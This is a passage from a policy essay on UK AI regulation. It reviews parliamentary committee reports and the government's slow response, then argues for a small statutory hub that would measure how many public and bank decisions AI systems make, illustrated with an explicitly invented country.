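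An earlier inquiry considered this arrangement workable. ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator* quotes its conclusion that every regulator should adapt to AI in its own sector. The inquiry also backed plans to make the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, independent and give it a basis in law, but the government never carried them out.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reached a different conclusion on September 14. After ten evidence hearings, the committee of MPs and peers found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" and warned that the resulting gaps would leave people harmed by AI without redress. It also criticised large AI developers' freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

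The report contains 59 numbered findings, of which 20 are recommendations, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. The main ones call for an AI bill that would:

- create a single independent body with a basis in law, which would monitor harms, receive complaints, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing
- require approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights
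- make organisations disclose and explain their use of AI when it significantly affects people
- ban some uses outright, including very powerful systems that could cause widespread harm and escape human control

This body would combine monitoring with enforcement, which has drawbacks. A bank that could face a penalty has more reason to dispute the figures than one filling in a confidential survey, and AI companies would lobby harder against a regulator than against an office that only published statistics. The body might also miss a quiet change like the one in the invented country, because it would look for harms and nobody there complained of any.

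The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also says that the "mere presence" of a person in the process does not amount to meaningful human involvement. This point would be more useful for detecting a loss of influence. If the law adopted that standard, a welfare agency would need records of how often its officials changed the software's decisions, and a monitor could collect those records.

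The government had two months to respond. It missed the deadline of November 14 and had not replied by December 1, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the closest thing to an answer, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In 2024, the government had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. Its 2026 programme instead included a bill to make regulators do more to support growth, according to the charity Glitch's *AI*.

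The two-month deadline is a parliamentary convention, so the government broke no law by missing it. It does, however, have a legal duty to respond to the Climate Change Committee's reports.

A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has proposed stronger oversight of the most advanced models. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in Britain's safety rules, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt the use of a dangerous system. Closing these gaps would give the AI Security Institute or a successor much better data about AI companies. But none of the ten concerns who makes decisions in the organisations that use AI, so officials could close them all and still not know how many benefit claims people rather than AI decide.

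Spreading the work across several agencies protects it from sudden abolition, because no single vote could close them all. But a government can quietly drop one question from a survey, and an agency that is short of money may cut its newest work first. Duffany reports that in June 2025 the head of GAO warned that proposed budget cuts would force it to invest less in science and technology, the work that was supposed to make OTA unnecessary. A draft US bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, would make GAO's technology office permanent by law. OTA's history suggests that the office would also need guaranteed money.

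### A small statutory hub

A hub would leave data collection to existing agencies, and an act of parliament would give it the job of combining their results. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, an American non-profit, proposed a similar arrangement for technology advice to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the academy wanted a small advisory office whose head would lead a council of the existing agencies to prevent duplication. Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) describes a British bill, proposed by a member of the House of Lords, that would create an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole system of regulation works.

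Neither proposal was designed to measure human influence. A hub for that purpose would need four things in its founding law:

1. The right to set common questions, such as how many decisions take effect before a person looks at the case, and to require named agencies to ask them.
2. A right to the agencies' totals, and to decision logs from ministries.
3. A fixed date for its yearly report, which no minister could delay.
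4. A duty on the responsible minister or regulator to respond to each finding by a deadline.

The hub could be cheap. The median EU fiscal council spends about €140,000 per employee, so a hub with 20 staff would cost roughly €2.8 million a year. The agencies would need extra money for new survey questions and audits. The hub would have less in-house expertise than an observatory. It would need a few people who understood statistics, AI systems and administrative law, and would have to rely on the agencies for other expertise.

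The hub could also find gaps that no agency has a reason to look for. If nobody counted automated decisions in schools, the hub could publish an empty row in its table and recommend an agency to fill it. Another gap is how far AI companies have automated their own research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for basic measures of this, such as how companies divide the work between people and AI. It also suggests secure systems that would let outside authorities see how companies use their most capable models internally. The hub could publish totals from such systems beside its figures for banks and ministries.

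The strongest objection to a hub is that it would inherit the weaknesses of the agencies that supply its data. A financial regulator that encourages banks to adopt AI may ask its questions half-heartedly, and a statistical office with low response rates would pass on poor data. An observatory with its own inspectors could avoid some of these problems. A hub would need at least a small budget to check the figures it received, for example by paying experienced assessors to decide a sample of benefit claims again.

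A hub would be as easy to abolish as OTA or Hungary's fiscal council. But if a government closed it, the statistical office, the auditor and the financial regulator could keep collecting the same figures, and a university could combine the ones they published. Closing an observatory would also end the data series. This is the best reason to prefer a hub for monitoring a change that takes ten years to see.

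In the invented country, a hub could have published its first figures in June 2029. They would have shown that AI systems decided 30% of benefit claims and bank loans in 2028, up from none the year before. The welfare minister and the financial regulator would have had to respond that autumn, about two years before the auditor's report. At that point the agency and the banks would still have employed many of the people who knew how to decide a case.
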